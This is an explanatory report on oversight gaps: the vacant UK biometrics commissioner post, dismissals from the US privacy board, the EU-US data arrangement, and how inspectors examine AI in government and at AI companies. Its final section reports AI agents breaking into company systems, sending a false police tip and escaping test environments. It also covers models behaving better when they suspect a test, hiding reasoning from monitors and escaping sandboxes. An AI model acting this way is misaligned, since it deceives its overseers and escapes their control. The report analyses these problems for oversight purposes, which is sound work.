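Tony Eastaugh replaced Sampson in December 2023. According to Local Government Lawyer, he expected to oversee a "seamless transition" once the bill took effect in the spring. But the bill fell in May 2024, when Parliament rose for a general election, and Eastaugh left in August. The government appointed no one until 1 July 2025, when the barrister Francesca Whitelaw became interim biometrics commissioner for four months. The camera post stayed empty until Webster took on both posts in November.

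Whitelaw inherited a queue of national security cases, in which a chief police officer had decided to keep someone's DNA or fingerprints and a commissioner had yet to review the decision. The Biometrics Commissioner's valedictory report gives these figures:

| National security retention decisions | Number |
|---|---|
| Awaiting review on 1 July 2025 | About 550 |
| Reviewed by 30 October 2025 | 136 |
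| Of these, approved | 115 |
| Of these, deletion ordered | 4 |
| Of these, challenged, with the police reply pending | 17 |
| Awaiting review on 30 October 2025 | 677 |

The queue grew because roughly 260 more cases arrived while Whitelaw reviewed 136. She couldn't start until 18 July because she needed training on the computer and security systems, and problems with the computer system then slowed her down. At that pace a single commissioner would never have cleared the backlog, so filling the post was not enough to restore the review.

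She did better with a separate queue of police applications to keep material from people they had arrested but never charged. That queue fell from 234 to 150. She considered 138 applications and 101 new ones arrived, which should have left 197. The report does not explain the difference, though police may have withdrawn some applications.

The commissioner's staff kept working throughout the vacancy, preparing recommendations for the next commissioner and training officers from 23 forces at an online workshop. They also ruled on police requests to withhold part of a case from the person whose material the police hoped to keep, for example to protect a witness. Police made ten such requests between January 2024 and March 2025, and the office's head of policy, acting because there was no commissioner, approved eight. Whitelaw later reviewed 18 applications with approved requests of this kind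 and never had to rely on the withheld information. That is reassuring, but the person affected had to trust an official who did not hold the statutory post.

However, no one could make the commissioner's own decisions or speak publicly with the commissioner's authority. Police leaders learned of the bias in their facial search software a month into the vacancy, when there was no commissioner to comment. A sitting commissioner might not have heard about it either, because the post carried no right to be told.

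Parliament also had to wait for an account of the vacancy. Whitelaw signed her report on 31 October 2025, and the government published it on 19 May 2026, 200 days later.

### Why police could keep the material

A chief officer's decision to keep biometrics for national security takes effect at once and lasts up to five years. However long the review takes, the police may lawfully keep the material unless a commissioner orders its destruction. Officers often choose a period of one year, so a decision made in September 2024 could have expired before any commissioner read it. In 2024/25 the counter-terrorism databases held material on 14,505 people, a fifth of whom had no conviction.

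The police faced a different deadline, because the computer system marks material for destruction when a retention decision expires, as the law requires. During the vacancy, counter-terrorism police noticed that some decisions would expire before a commissioner could review them, and that the system would destroy the material before a chief officer could consider renewing the decisions. The commissioner's office, the Home Office and the police devised a way to send these cases back to chief officers in time, so that the police would not lose the material because of the vacancy. The people whose material was held still had no independent review.

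The opposite default would require the police to destroy the material unless a commissioner confirmed the decision within, say, six months. If that rule had applied to the 550 waiting cases, then at Whitelaw's rates the police would have destroyed about 465 records that she would have approved and 16 that she would have ordered deleted. Losing the approved records could be serious. Police lost biometrics in 26 cases between January 2024 and March 2025 through missed deadlines and other errors, and they classed three of those losses as high risk.

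But a government that knew it would lose those records would probably not leave the post empty for eleven months. Interception already works this way, because the double lock means that ministers who want warrants have to keep appointing judges.

A milder rule would let police keep unreviewed records but not search them. This also has a drawback, because police made 260 matches with material held under national security decisions during those fifteen months. It would be simpler to have a judicial commissioner take over the cases automatically whenever the biometrics post is vacant. Police would not have to delete any records, and the government could no longer suspend the review by leaving the post empty.

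### Whether police decisions got worse

If review deters weak decisions, decisions made during the vacancy should be worse than earlier ones. Whitelaw ordered four deletions for 115 approvals. In the periods since 2020 for which the Biometrics Commissioner gives both figures, her predecessors ordered five deletions for 1,531 approvals. Relative to approvals, deletions were about ten times as common in her cases.

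The difference is probably too large to be chance, but it has other possible causes. Whitelaw may have been stricter. Some decisions had waited for months, during which the reasons for keeping the material may have weakened. She also gave priority to cases that the police had reconsidered because they were about to expire, so the cases she reviewed were not a random sample.

Challenges had already become less common before the vacancy. In the last nine months of 2023, the commissioner challenged or queried 58 decisions and approved 227. From January 2024 to March 2025, there were 16 challenges and 222 approvals, all before Eastaugh left in August. The office may have pressed the police less hard because it expected to close, or the police may have prepared better cases. In this later period, about 7% of the cases a commissioner dealt with were challenged. The valedictory report gives a rate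 of about 2% because it counts all the decisions chief officers made, including hundreds that no commissioner had seen.

Webster could learn more by mixing decisions made during the vacancy with older ones and having them all reviewed again blind. But this would test only the written decisions, because the camera side of the job had no queue of cases to count.

Nor does the backlog refute the abolition plan, which would have moved these cases to another office instead of leaving them unread.

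### The American privacy board

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump took office, a White House official emailed two Democratic members of the United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and told them to resign within two days or lose their posts. They refused, and Trump dismissed them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. He also dismissed the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who did not join their lawsuit, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

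This left Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member of a board that needs three for a quorum. The board could no longer open investigations or adopt reports and recommendations. Its staff could continue existing projects, and in May 2025 they published a report on facial recognition at airports, though a staff report does not carry the authority of a bipartisan board.

The board lacked a quorum from early 2017 until October 2018 because of unfilled seats. Governments can therefore get much the same result as dismissing members by leaving seats empty, which rarely gives anyone grounds to sue.

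LeBlanc and Felten sued, alleging that the sole purpose of the dismissals was to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy. On 21 May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had once presided over the secret surveillance court, ruled the dismissals unlawful. The board's statute does not expressly limit the President's power to remove members, but Walton found an implied limit in the independence Congress had given them. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes him as writing that members would otherwise be "beholden to the very authority" they oversee.

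Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order while the government appealed. The judges thought the government would probably win, because senior officials serve at the President's pleasure unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The dismissed members replied that Congress had deleted the wording that made them serve at the President's "pleasure" and had given them fixed terms, according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). This is a strong argument about what Congress intended, but Congress could easily have added an express protection against dismissal and did not.

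In October 2025 the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a larger case about the President's power to dismiss officials. Because of the delay, Felten can no longer be reinstated, as his term had formally expired and he could have stayed on only until 29 January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs to January 2028.

### The Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals

The larger case concerned Rebecca Slaughter's dismissal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The law allowed the President to dismiss her only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Trump's administration alleged none of these and told her that her service was "inconsistent with" its priorities, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports.

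On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three, overturning a 1935 precedent that had protected members of independent commissions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected President, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the President, who must be free to dismiss them.

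The argument has some democratic merit, since voters can remove a President but not a commissioner. The three dissenting judges replied that the Constitution does not mention a power of removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. They also asked why the majority's principle should not apply to the Federal Reserve, the central bank, whose governors kept their protection in a separate ruling the same day.

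*Slaughter* does not clearly decide the privacy board's case. The majority described executive power mainly as power over private parties, such as making rules for companies or suing them, while the privacy board only reviews, advises and reports. But LeBlanc would have to persuade the court both that the board's statute implicitly protects members from dismissal and that the Constitution allows this protection.

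The case was still open in mid-November 2026, when James (2026) urged the appeals court to side with the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Birle (2026) reports in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that a panel of that court considered Trump's removal of members of two obscure government boards on 17 November. The same court had already upheld dismissals from the federal labour and personnel boards in December 2025, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the personnel board member's case the day after it decided *Slaughter*, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*.

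The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could limit presidential control by requiring a quorum before an agency acts. This might work for a regulator, because a President who dismissed too many members could not use the agency's powers. But applied to an oversight board, the same rule lets a President stop oversight by dismissing members. Congress could instead let the remaining members and staff keep using the board's access rights and publish what they find.

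### Inspectors general and a civil rights office

On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". He did not give Congress the thirty days' notice that the law requires. Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law. She declined to reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

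The offices stayed open because the law gives them their own staff and budgets, and deputies could take over as acting heads. Audits and investigations continued. But an acting head whom the President can replace at any time has reason to avoid awkward subjects, and no official figures show which investigations an office chose not to open.

In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security moved to lay off nearly everyone in its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which Margo Schlanger once ran. The department accused the office of obstructing immigration enforcement. Most work on complaints stopped, including complaints from people in immigration detention, while the department continued to detain people. After civil rights groups sued, the department said that it had not abolished the office and would carry out its statutory duties with far fewer staff. Such cuts are possible when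 a statute lists an office's duties but does not guarantee it staff.

Before-and-after comparisons are even harder here than in Britain. A rise in abuses could have several causes, because the administration changed immigration policy, agency staff and the overseers at about the same time. A fall in reported abuses could mean that no one was taking complaints.

### The data transfer arrangement with Europe

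European law normally lets companies send personal data freely to a foreign country only if the European Commission has found that the country protects the data adequately. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two such arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because of American surveillance, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts. The Commission approved a third in 2023, relying partly on the privacy board to check whether intelligence agencies followed new privacy rules and whether a new complaints process worked. That process includes a Data Protection Review Court, set up inside the U.S. executive branch to hear complaints from Europeans.

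Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the arrangement. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It judged the arrangement by the facts and law of 2023, so the dismissals of January 2025 could not support his case. It also held that review after bulk collection could be enough. Latombe appealed, and *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) records that he wants the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's decision itself.

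The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). By then more than 3,700 organisations were using the arrangement. *Slaughter* had given critics of the arrangement another argument, because it also relies on the FTC to enforce companies' privacy promises and refers expressly to FTC members' protection from dismissal. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, asked the European Commission in July to review the arrangement. Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose cases brought down the two earlier arrangements, was preparing another challenge.

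American and European officials defended the arrangement at a conference that month. Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department saw no practical effect, because the FTC still has the power and duty to enforce the law. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission added that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the arrangement, not government access to data.

Klingvall's distinction is fair for *Slaughter*, but it does not help with the privacy board, whose work concerns government access. An agency's privacy rules can remain in force while the board that should check them has no quorum. BCLP's *The EU-US Data Privacy Framework survives an annulment challenge* explains that the General Court's ruling confirmed the Commission may keep reviewing the arrangement as American law changes, so the Commission can consider the lack of a quorum even if the courts in the Latombe case cannot.

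Meanwhile the transfers continue and, like the British police files, remain lawful until someone with the power to stop them does so. The Commission's next scheduled evaluation is in 2027, according to Euronews (2025), two years after the board lost its quorum.

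## How oversight offices inspect government use of AI

An oversight office with a commissioner, a full staff and access to every file can still be unable to inspect an AI system. Officials write warrants and case notes for other people to read, but a trained model is a very large set of numbers, and an inspector can learn almost nothing from those numbers about why the model ranked one message above another. Since 2024, several offices have tried to work out what they should examine instead.

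### What counts as AI for IPCO

In March 2025 IPCO published its "Scope of Interest in AI", which its inspectors use to decide which systems to ask about. It covers any system that operates autonomously, adapts to new information, or generates new outputs such as text, images or predictions. In its report for 2024, IPCO explained that this includes off-the-shelf products and AI features inside ordinary software. Including these is sensible because a detective who presses the transcription button in a video-call program may not think of it as AI, and the force may never have formally decided to use it.

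The system must also be connected with investigatory powers. IPCO is interested in AI that helps officials apply for those powers, helps them carry out the authorised activity, analyses the data they obtain, or manages how they keep, share and delete it. If a police force uses the same chatbot to draft warrant applications and press releases, only its use for the applications concerns IPCO.

IPCO (2025) named two main concerns when it announced the document. AI may let an authority investigate more people, and it may change how far an investigation intrudes on the privacy of its targets and bystanders. Inspectors who check one file at a time could easily miss the increase in numbers, because each file may look as well justified as before even if software lets a team investigate a thousand suspects instead of fifty.

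So far, inspectors use the document as the basis for discussions about how each authority uses AI. This is an early step, because inspectors learn only what officials know about and choose to mention. The document doesn't limit IPCO's legal powers, so inspectors can still examine tools that don't count as AI, such as a crude keyword filter.

### A ranking model at four stages

IPCO had help with the document from its Technology Advisory Panel, a small group of scientists and engineers that the commissioner must maintain by law. In April 2025 the panel published the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid*, a list of questions for anyone who has to judge whether an AI model is the right tool for a task. The aid is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality, so an agency that answers the questions poorly has not necessarily broken the law. But the questions cover a model's whole life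 cycle, and an inspector could ask nearly all of them.

Suppose an agency intercepts 100,000 messages a day and its analysts have time to read 1,000. It trains a model on past messages that analysts marked as important. The model scores each new message, and the analysts read the 1,000 with the highest scores.

At the concept stage, before anyone builds the model, the panel asks whether it is a new capability or a small improvement, why simple rules would not do the job, and why the past should be a good guide to the future. The last question is difficult for this agency, because a model that learns what mattered in old investigations may give low scores to a new group that uses different slang. The agency should also compare the harm of missing a message with the harm of reading an innocent one. Analysts have much more reason to read extra messages when an attack may be hours away than in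 a routine fraud case.

**Development.** Most of the panel's questions about training and testing concern data: where it came from, whether the agency needs so much of it, who labelled it and how well. In this case, analysts labelled only the messages they opened, so the model may learn their old habits, including their mistakes. If the agency adapted a model from an outside supplier, it must also make sure no intercepted messages leak to the supplier.

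Testing how many important messages a model misses is hard. Suppose 100 of the day's messages matter and the model puts 80 of them in the top 1,000. Analysts who read those 1,000 will see that 920 were useless, but they won't see the 20 important messages left among the 99,000 unread. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of those 20, someone would have to read almost 14,000 unread messages chosen at random, nearly all of them private and irrelevant. The panel asks whether more intrusion during testing could mean less intrusion later, and in this case it might. A less intrusive test is to mix in important messages from closed cases and see how high the model ranks them, though this shows only whether it can find the kinds of threat the agency already knows. The agency should also test each language separately, because a good average can hide poor results in one of them.

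Once the model is running, an inspector should check whether the agency uses it on the kind of data it was tested on. A model tested on emails may do badly on transcripts of phone calls. The panel also asks whether people can understand the results, whether the agency can stop the process partway, and whether people can check results as fast as the model produces them. Ten analysts who can each read 100 messages a day can review 1,000 in total. If the agency raised the daily total to 20,000, it could still say the process included human review, but that review would be very limited.

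**Exploitation of results.** The last questions are about who receives the results and what they do with them. The panel is particularly interested in chains, in which one model's results become data for another model or for retraining the same one. In this example, analysts read and label the top messages, and the agency retrains the model on those labels. The model never learns from the important messages it ranked too low, because nobody read them. Caveats can also be left out when a score is passed on. If an officer cites a suspect's high score in an application for a new warrant, the judge needs to know how often such scores are wrong.

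### What a warrant leaves open

A judge who approves an interception warrant decides whether an agency may collect certain messages for a certain purpose. The agency may not yet have the model that will analyse them. In *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence, Horsley (2026), explained that a warrant there would authorise the intrusion, "not the use of AI as such". The country's intelligence law does not expressly mention AI, so whether a use is lawful depends on what the agency does with AI.

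An agency with a warrant to read a fraud suspect's messages could use a model to infer from them that he is depressed, gay or about to leave his wife, and to draw similar conclusions about people who wrote to him. The agency collects nothing new, so it may not need a new warrant, even though the judge never considered these inferences. British law restricts what agencies do with material after collecting it. For example, it limits copying and retention, and a bulk warrant must state the purposes for which analysts may examine the material. But a purpose such as counter-terrorism allows many kinds of inference.

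The problem exists even without AI. Dutch intelligence services filter intercepted traffic for the investigation that was approved, but can then search the filtered data for other investigations. CTIVD's *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens*, a summary of an inspection of these filters, notes that the law allows this but questions whether lawmakers foresaw it.

Safeguards have to start before an analyst reads any messages, because a model can already have drawn a conclusion about a named person, and the agency may act on it. An agency could reply that ranking protects privacy, because analysts read 1,000 messages and leave 99,000 alone. The Strasbourg court's 2021 judgments on bulk interception, which treated the intrusion as growing at each stage from automatic collection to an analyst reading the content, give this argument some support. When the agency can act on a model's conclusions,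 however, some of the serious intrusion can occur before that last stage.

IPCO could deal with much of this without a new law. It has already used its right to information to make authorities state the period covered by their requests to American companies. It could likewise require every warrant application to name the models that will process the material and describe what the authority will use them to infer.

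### The records an inspector needs

An inspector who wants to check the ranking model can't rely on the agency's AI policy. The useful evidence is in records that the agency has to create while it builds and runs the system:

| Record | What an inspector can check with it |
|---|---|
| Training data, with sources and labels | Whether the agency was allowed to train on this material, and which groups it covers badly |
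| Model versions, with dates | Which version ranked the messages in a particular case, and whether anyone had tested it |
| Thresholds and other settings | Who decided how many messages analysts would see, and whether anyone changed the number during an operation |
| Logs | Who ran the model, on what data and under which warrant |
| Overrides | How often analysts rejected a high score or found something important below the cut-off |
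| Error rates | How many false alarms and misses there were, for each language and community as well as overall |

The agency has to keep old versions of the model itself, as well as notes about them. Training often involves chance, so retraining a model on the same data may produce slightly different rankings. Without the original version, an inspector can't establish why an analyst saw one message and not another.

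If analysts never override the model's scores, the model may be excellent, or the analysts may have stopped checking. Inspectors can tell the difference by giving analysts a few messages with deliberately wrong scores.

### What reviews abroad have found

Reviewers in different countries have reached quite different conclusions, partly because they examined different things.

Jessup, then Australia's inspector-general, sent written questions to six intelligence agencies for *Preliminary Inquiry* (2024) and followed up where necessary. He identified no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights. The agencies mostly used AI to help analysts make sense of large datasets, and some used AI to monitor other AI. None let AI act or decide autonomously, though a small number wanted to explore more autonomous systems. In all three of his recommendations, Jessup advised agencies to continue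 existing work, such as making their systems easier to audit.

This is weak evidence that the systems worked properly. His report doesn't describe any test of a model or check of its logs, so the findings depend heavily on the agencies' own answers. But a preliminary inquiry is meant to establish whether a full one is necessary, and he decided it wasn't.

Horsley examined how New Zealand's two intelligence agencies assess, approve and deploy AI, and in June 2026 published a summary of his classified report. He found that the agencies were cautious, but that guidance for AI tools was spread across their document systems and some of the paperwork described the risks poorly. He wanted one up-to-date source of information for each tool. An expert group inside the agencies is creating a central list of systems and a way to assess their risks.

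He was reassured that neither agency relied on AI outputs for decisions. They did, however, use AI for triage, sorting a large amount of data so that people can examine part of it. These findings are hard to reconcile completely, because an analyst makes the decision about each message that reaches the top of the list, but the model's ranking in practice determines which messages nobody will read. An inspector who asks only whether a human makes the final decision will miss this.

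The harshest findings come from the Netherlands, and they concern the data that AI would use rather than AI itself. CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) examined how the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services handle bulk personal datasets. Some staff unlawfully had access to restricted datasets without authorisation or after their authorisation had ended. The services had also failed to recognise some collections as bulk datasets, and no one had central control of data spread across many departments. CTIVD considered the legal safeguards adequate but poorly applied. It warned that AI could increase both the usefulness of the data and the intrusion.

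An agency that doesn't know where all its bulk data is can't reliably say what it trained a model on, so it would struggle to produce even the first record in the table above. The services are working on software that would limit access to the duration of each permission, and the government has said they will also extend their logs.

In *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in order* (2026), the digital rights group Bits of Freedom reads the report as showing that the services already appear to be training their own AI on people's data, and argues that they aren't allowed to. CTIVD did find that the law provides no basis for the services' policy of using bulk datasets to support their work, as distinct from using them in investigations. If training counts as support, that is a serious gap, which lawmakers can address because the government is revising the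 intelligence law.

Canada's review started later. Overseers from five allied countries compared their approaches to AI in London in October 2025, according to FIORC's *2025 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council* (2025). NSIRA described its plans there, and later that month it told ministers it was opening a review of how departments define, use and govern AI. NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) relies on its usual right of access to everything except cabinet confidences. CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026) reported that CSIS, Canada's security service, planned to test AI for transcribing and translating material in early 2026, so NSIRA can ask for good records before the tools are in general use.

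Since 2015, France has regulated its intelligence services' use of algorithms to detect possible terrorist threats in communications data. Lawmakers have since added other purposes. The Prime Minister authorises each algorithm after an opinion from CNCTR, the French oversight commission, which has permanent access to the system and must be told of any change to it. The first authorisation lasts two months. To renew it, the services must report how many identifiers, such as phone numbers, the algorithm flagged and analyse how relevant they were. The services need a further authorisation before they can identify the people behind those identifiers.

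The French rule comes closest to what the ranking model needs, because the overseer sees results before the algorithm can continue. Those results cover false alarms but not misses, since the services can only analyse what the algorithm flagged. They are also mostly secret.

### Access to documents under the EU's AI Act

Article 77 of the EU's AI Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, request and read any documentation the Act requires for a "high-risk" system, if they need it to do their job. The high-risk category includes several police uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence. If the documents aren't enough to show whether someone's rights have been breached, the body can ask the national regulator responsible for AI products to organise a technical test.

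This right has applied since 2 August 2026, but many of the documents don't have to exist yet. EU lawmakers postponed the main duties for high-risk police systems from that date to 2 December 2027. For systems that public authorities already have by then, the duties generally don't apply until August 2030, unless the design changes significantly.

The Act also has special rules for law enforcement. Police register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. If a police force or immigration authority develops a system itself, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only regulators' staff with security clearance may read them. A supplier can also argue that a system isn't high-risk because it only prepares material for a human to assess. A police version of the ranking model might qualify for this exemption unless it profiles people, which would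 always make it high-risk. An inspector should therefore start by requesting the supplier's reasons for its classification.

The EU AI Act mostly does not cover intelligence services, because it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a private contractor. If a company sells the same model to the police and to an intelligence service, Article 77 can help an oversight office examine the police's use of it, but the intelligence service answers only to its national overseer. Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent of Article 77.

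### Whether a part-time panel is enough

IPCO depends heavily on its Technology Advisory Panel for technical advice. The panel has six members, each contracted for 20 days a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*. Their combined 120 days equal a little over half of one full-time job. Members split their time about equally between advising the judges, joining inspections and following new technology, which leaves about 40 days a year for inspections of more than 600 public authorities. In 2019, inspectors spent 48 days at MI5 alone, with the panel's help, after the agency revealed its data storage failures.

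Muffy Calder, the computer scientist who chairs the panel, is confident that it can keep up. She told Computer Weekly that the members' expertise overlaps, that they know whom to ask when a subject is new to them, and that she works more than her contracted days. The panel has its own legal power to demand information but has never used it, because she prefers to work through trust. She also said no one had ignored the panel's advice during her time there.

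Caroline Wilson Palow of Privacy International, which took MI5 to court over its data storage, replied that overseers must "verify, not trust alone". The Agent X case supports her view, since IPCO removed a correct finding after MI5 gave it a false assurance. Half of the panel's members come from the defence industry or the intelligence services. They probably understand the systems better than an outsider would, but may also be more willing to accept a former colleague's explanation.

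Calder's answer is convincing for the panel's advisory work, because six good scientists can write the right questions and explain the answers to a judge. But they can't check the answers at hundreds of authorities, especially as suppliers update their models. IPCO needs full-time inspectors who can read logs and run tests to do that, and its budget has been shrinking.

Australia has a similar shortage. The inspector-general's office (IGIS) had 49 ongoing employees in June 2025 and was struggling to recruit specialists, according to its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). A year later its remit grew to ten agencies. Its *Corporate Plan 2026-27* (2026) mentions one dedicated technical adviser, who is on secondment, and the office may lose that person's knowledge when the secondment ends. IGIS doesn't use AI in its core oversight work. IPCO had only begun to explore doing so in late 2024, although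 software that searched logs for unusual activity could save inspectors a lot of time.

In the Netherlands, a shortage of oversight capacity has also held back the intelligence agencies. TIB, which approves operations in advance, refused to assess requests under the temporary act of 2024 unless CTIVD could supervise the operations that followed. The agencies therefore had to start using their new powers in stages, which gave the government a reason to care whether CTIVD was ready. CTIVD reported that from October 2025 it was ready to supervise everything in the act except automated analysis of data from bulk interception.

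## Inspecting the companies that build advanced AI

IPCO has a statutory right to make MI5 hand over a model's logs. Most people who inspect the companies that build advanced AI have only the access granted by a contract, which the company could have refused to sign.

Events in 2026 showed how much there is to inspect. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent several days breaking into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Agents from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini got out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

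The Hugging Face attack happened well before the stage at which outsiders usually test a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught it. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to do more of this work inside companies, so it has an interest in the argument. But the argument is sound, because a test in the week before release can't prevent an attack that happened months earlier.

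### Four levels of access

How much an inspector can learn about a model depends on what the company lets them see:

| Level | What the inspector can do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Querying | Send prompts and read the answers | Some of what the model can do |
| Reasoning and logs | Read what the model writes while it works, and the record of its actions | How it reached an answer, and what it did along the way |
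| Internal workings | Measure activity inside the model, alter it or train it further | Abilities and tendencies that ordinary prompts don't bring out |
| Training and internal use | Study training data, earlier versions and incident records, and talk to staff | Where a behaviour came from, and what happened before release |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) sets out much of the case for giving inspectors more than "black-box" access, which only lets them query a model. If a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, an inspector who can only send prompts can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to refuse. An inspector who can train it a little further can often remove the refusal and find out. The paper also argues that auditors should see training data, documentation and the company's own test results, which help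 to trace a fault to its cause.

Their paper argued mainly from other people's research. A more direct test came in 2025, when Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The experiment, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, involved only four teams and one purpose-built model, and it doesn't separate the value of seeing the internal workings from the value of seeing the data. It does show that capable people can question a model for days and miss its main fault.

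Reading a model's reasoning is an easier improvement, because many models write out their working in ordinary language before they answer. But this reasoning can leave things out. Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by putting hints to the right answer in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

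Until recently, outsiders mostly worked at the first level. OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 they examined areas such as deception, cyberattacks and the ability to work alone for long periods. These tests produced useful measurements of what the models could do, but they could not show how OpenAI used the models internally or whether anyone monitored that use.

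### When a model suspects a test

AI models may behave better when they are being tested, just as police officers may when an inspector visits. Models can often recognise a test from its artificial details. In a test before release, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives this figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

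Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects 96% of tests. An inspector who runs 1,000 tests should expect to see two cases of misbehaviour instead of fifty, and would probably report that the model is very safe. This is the worst case, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as usual. But the inspector can't tell from the test results alone whether the model's suspicion changed its behaviour.

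Access to a model's internals helps inspectors test how it behaves. In 2025, Anthropic weakened the internal patterns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise artificial scenarios, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common in tests. An inspector who could only prompt the model could not have run that check. Records of the model's real work are even better evidence because nobody staged them, but the company holds them.

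The AISI report is mainly about *monitorability*, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Companies now commonly use one AI model to watch another and block harmful actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

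One such property is that models need to write their working down. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong mathematics competitor about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

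AISI also asked models to break out of a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what software can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure overstates the risk, because AISI tested a version with its safeguards off and the model refused to try in 64% of the runs. If every other run counted as an attempt, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor also caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

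AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Access to reasoning and logs will therefore probably become less useful to inspectors each year. They will have to rely more on the other two levels of access, which companies are most reluctant to grant.

### Embedded assessors

An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside an AI company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having such assessors and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised "employee-like access" as well. Both companies also joined a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent evaluators.

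Anthropic began with METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced models, and announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in Japan in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

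Anthropic can require narrow redactions to what METR publishes but can't block it, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Under the older terms, which still governed a review that METR published five days after the announcement, Anthropic could veto the whole text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything. But they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had seen less that Anthropic might want to hide.

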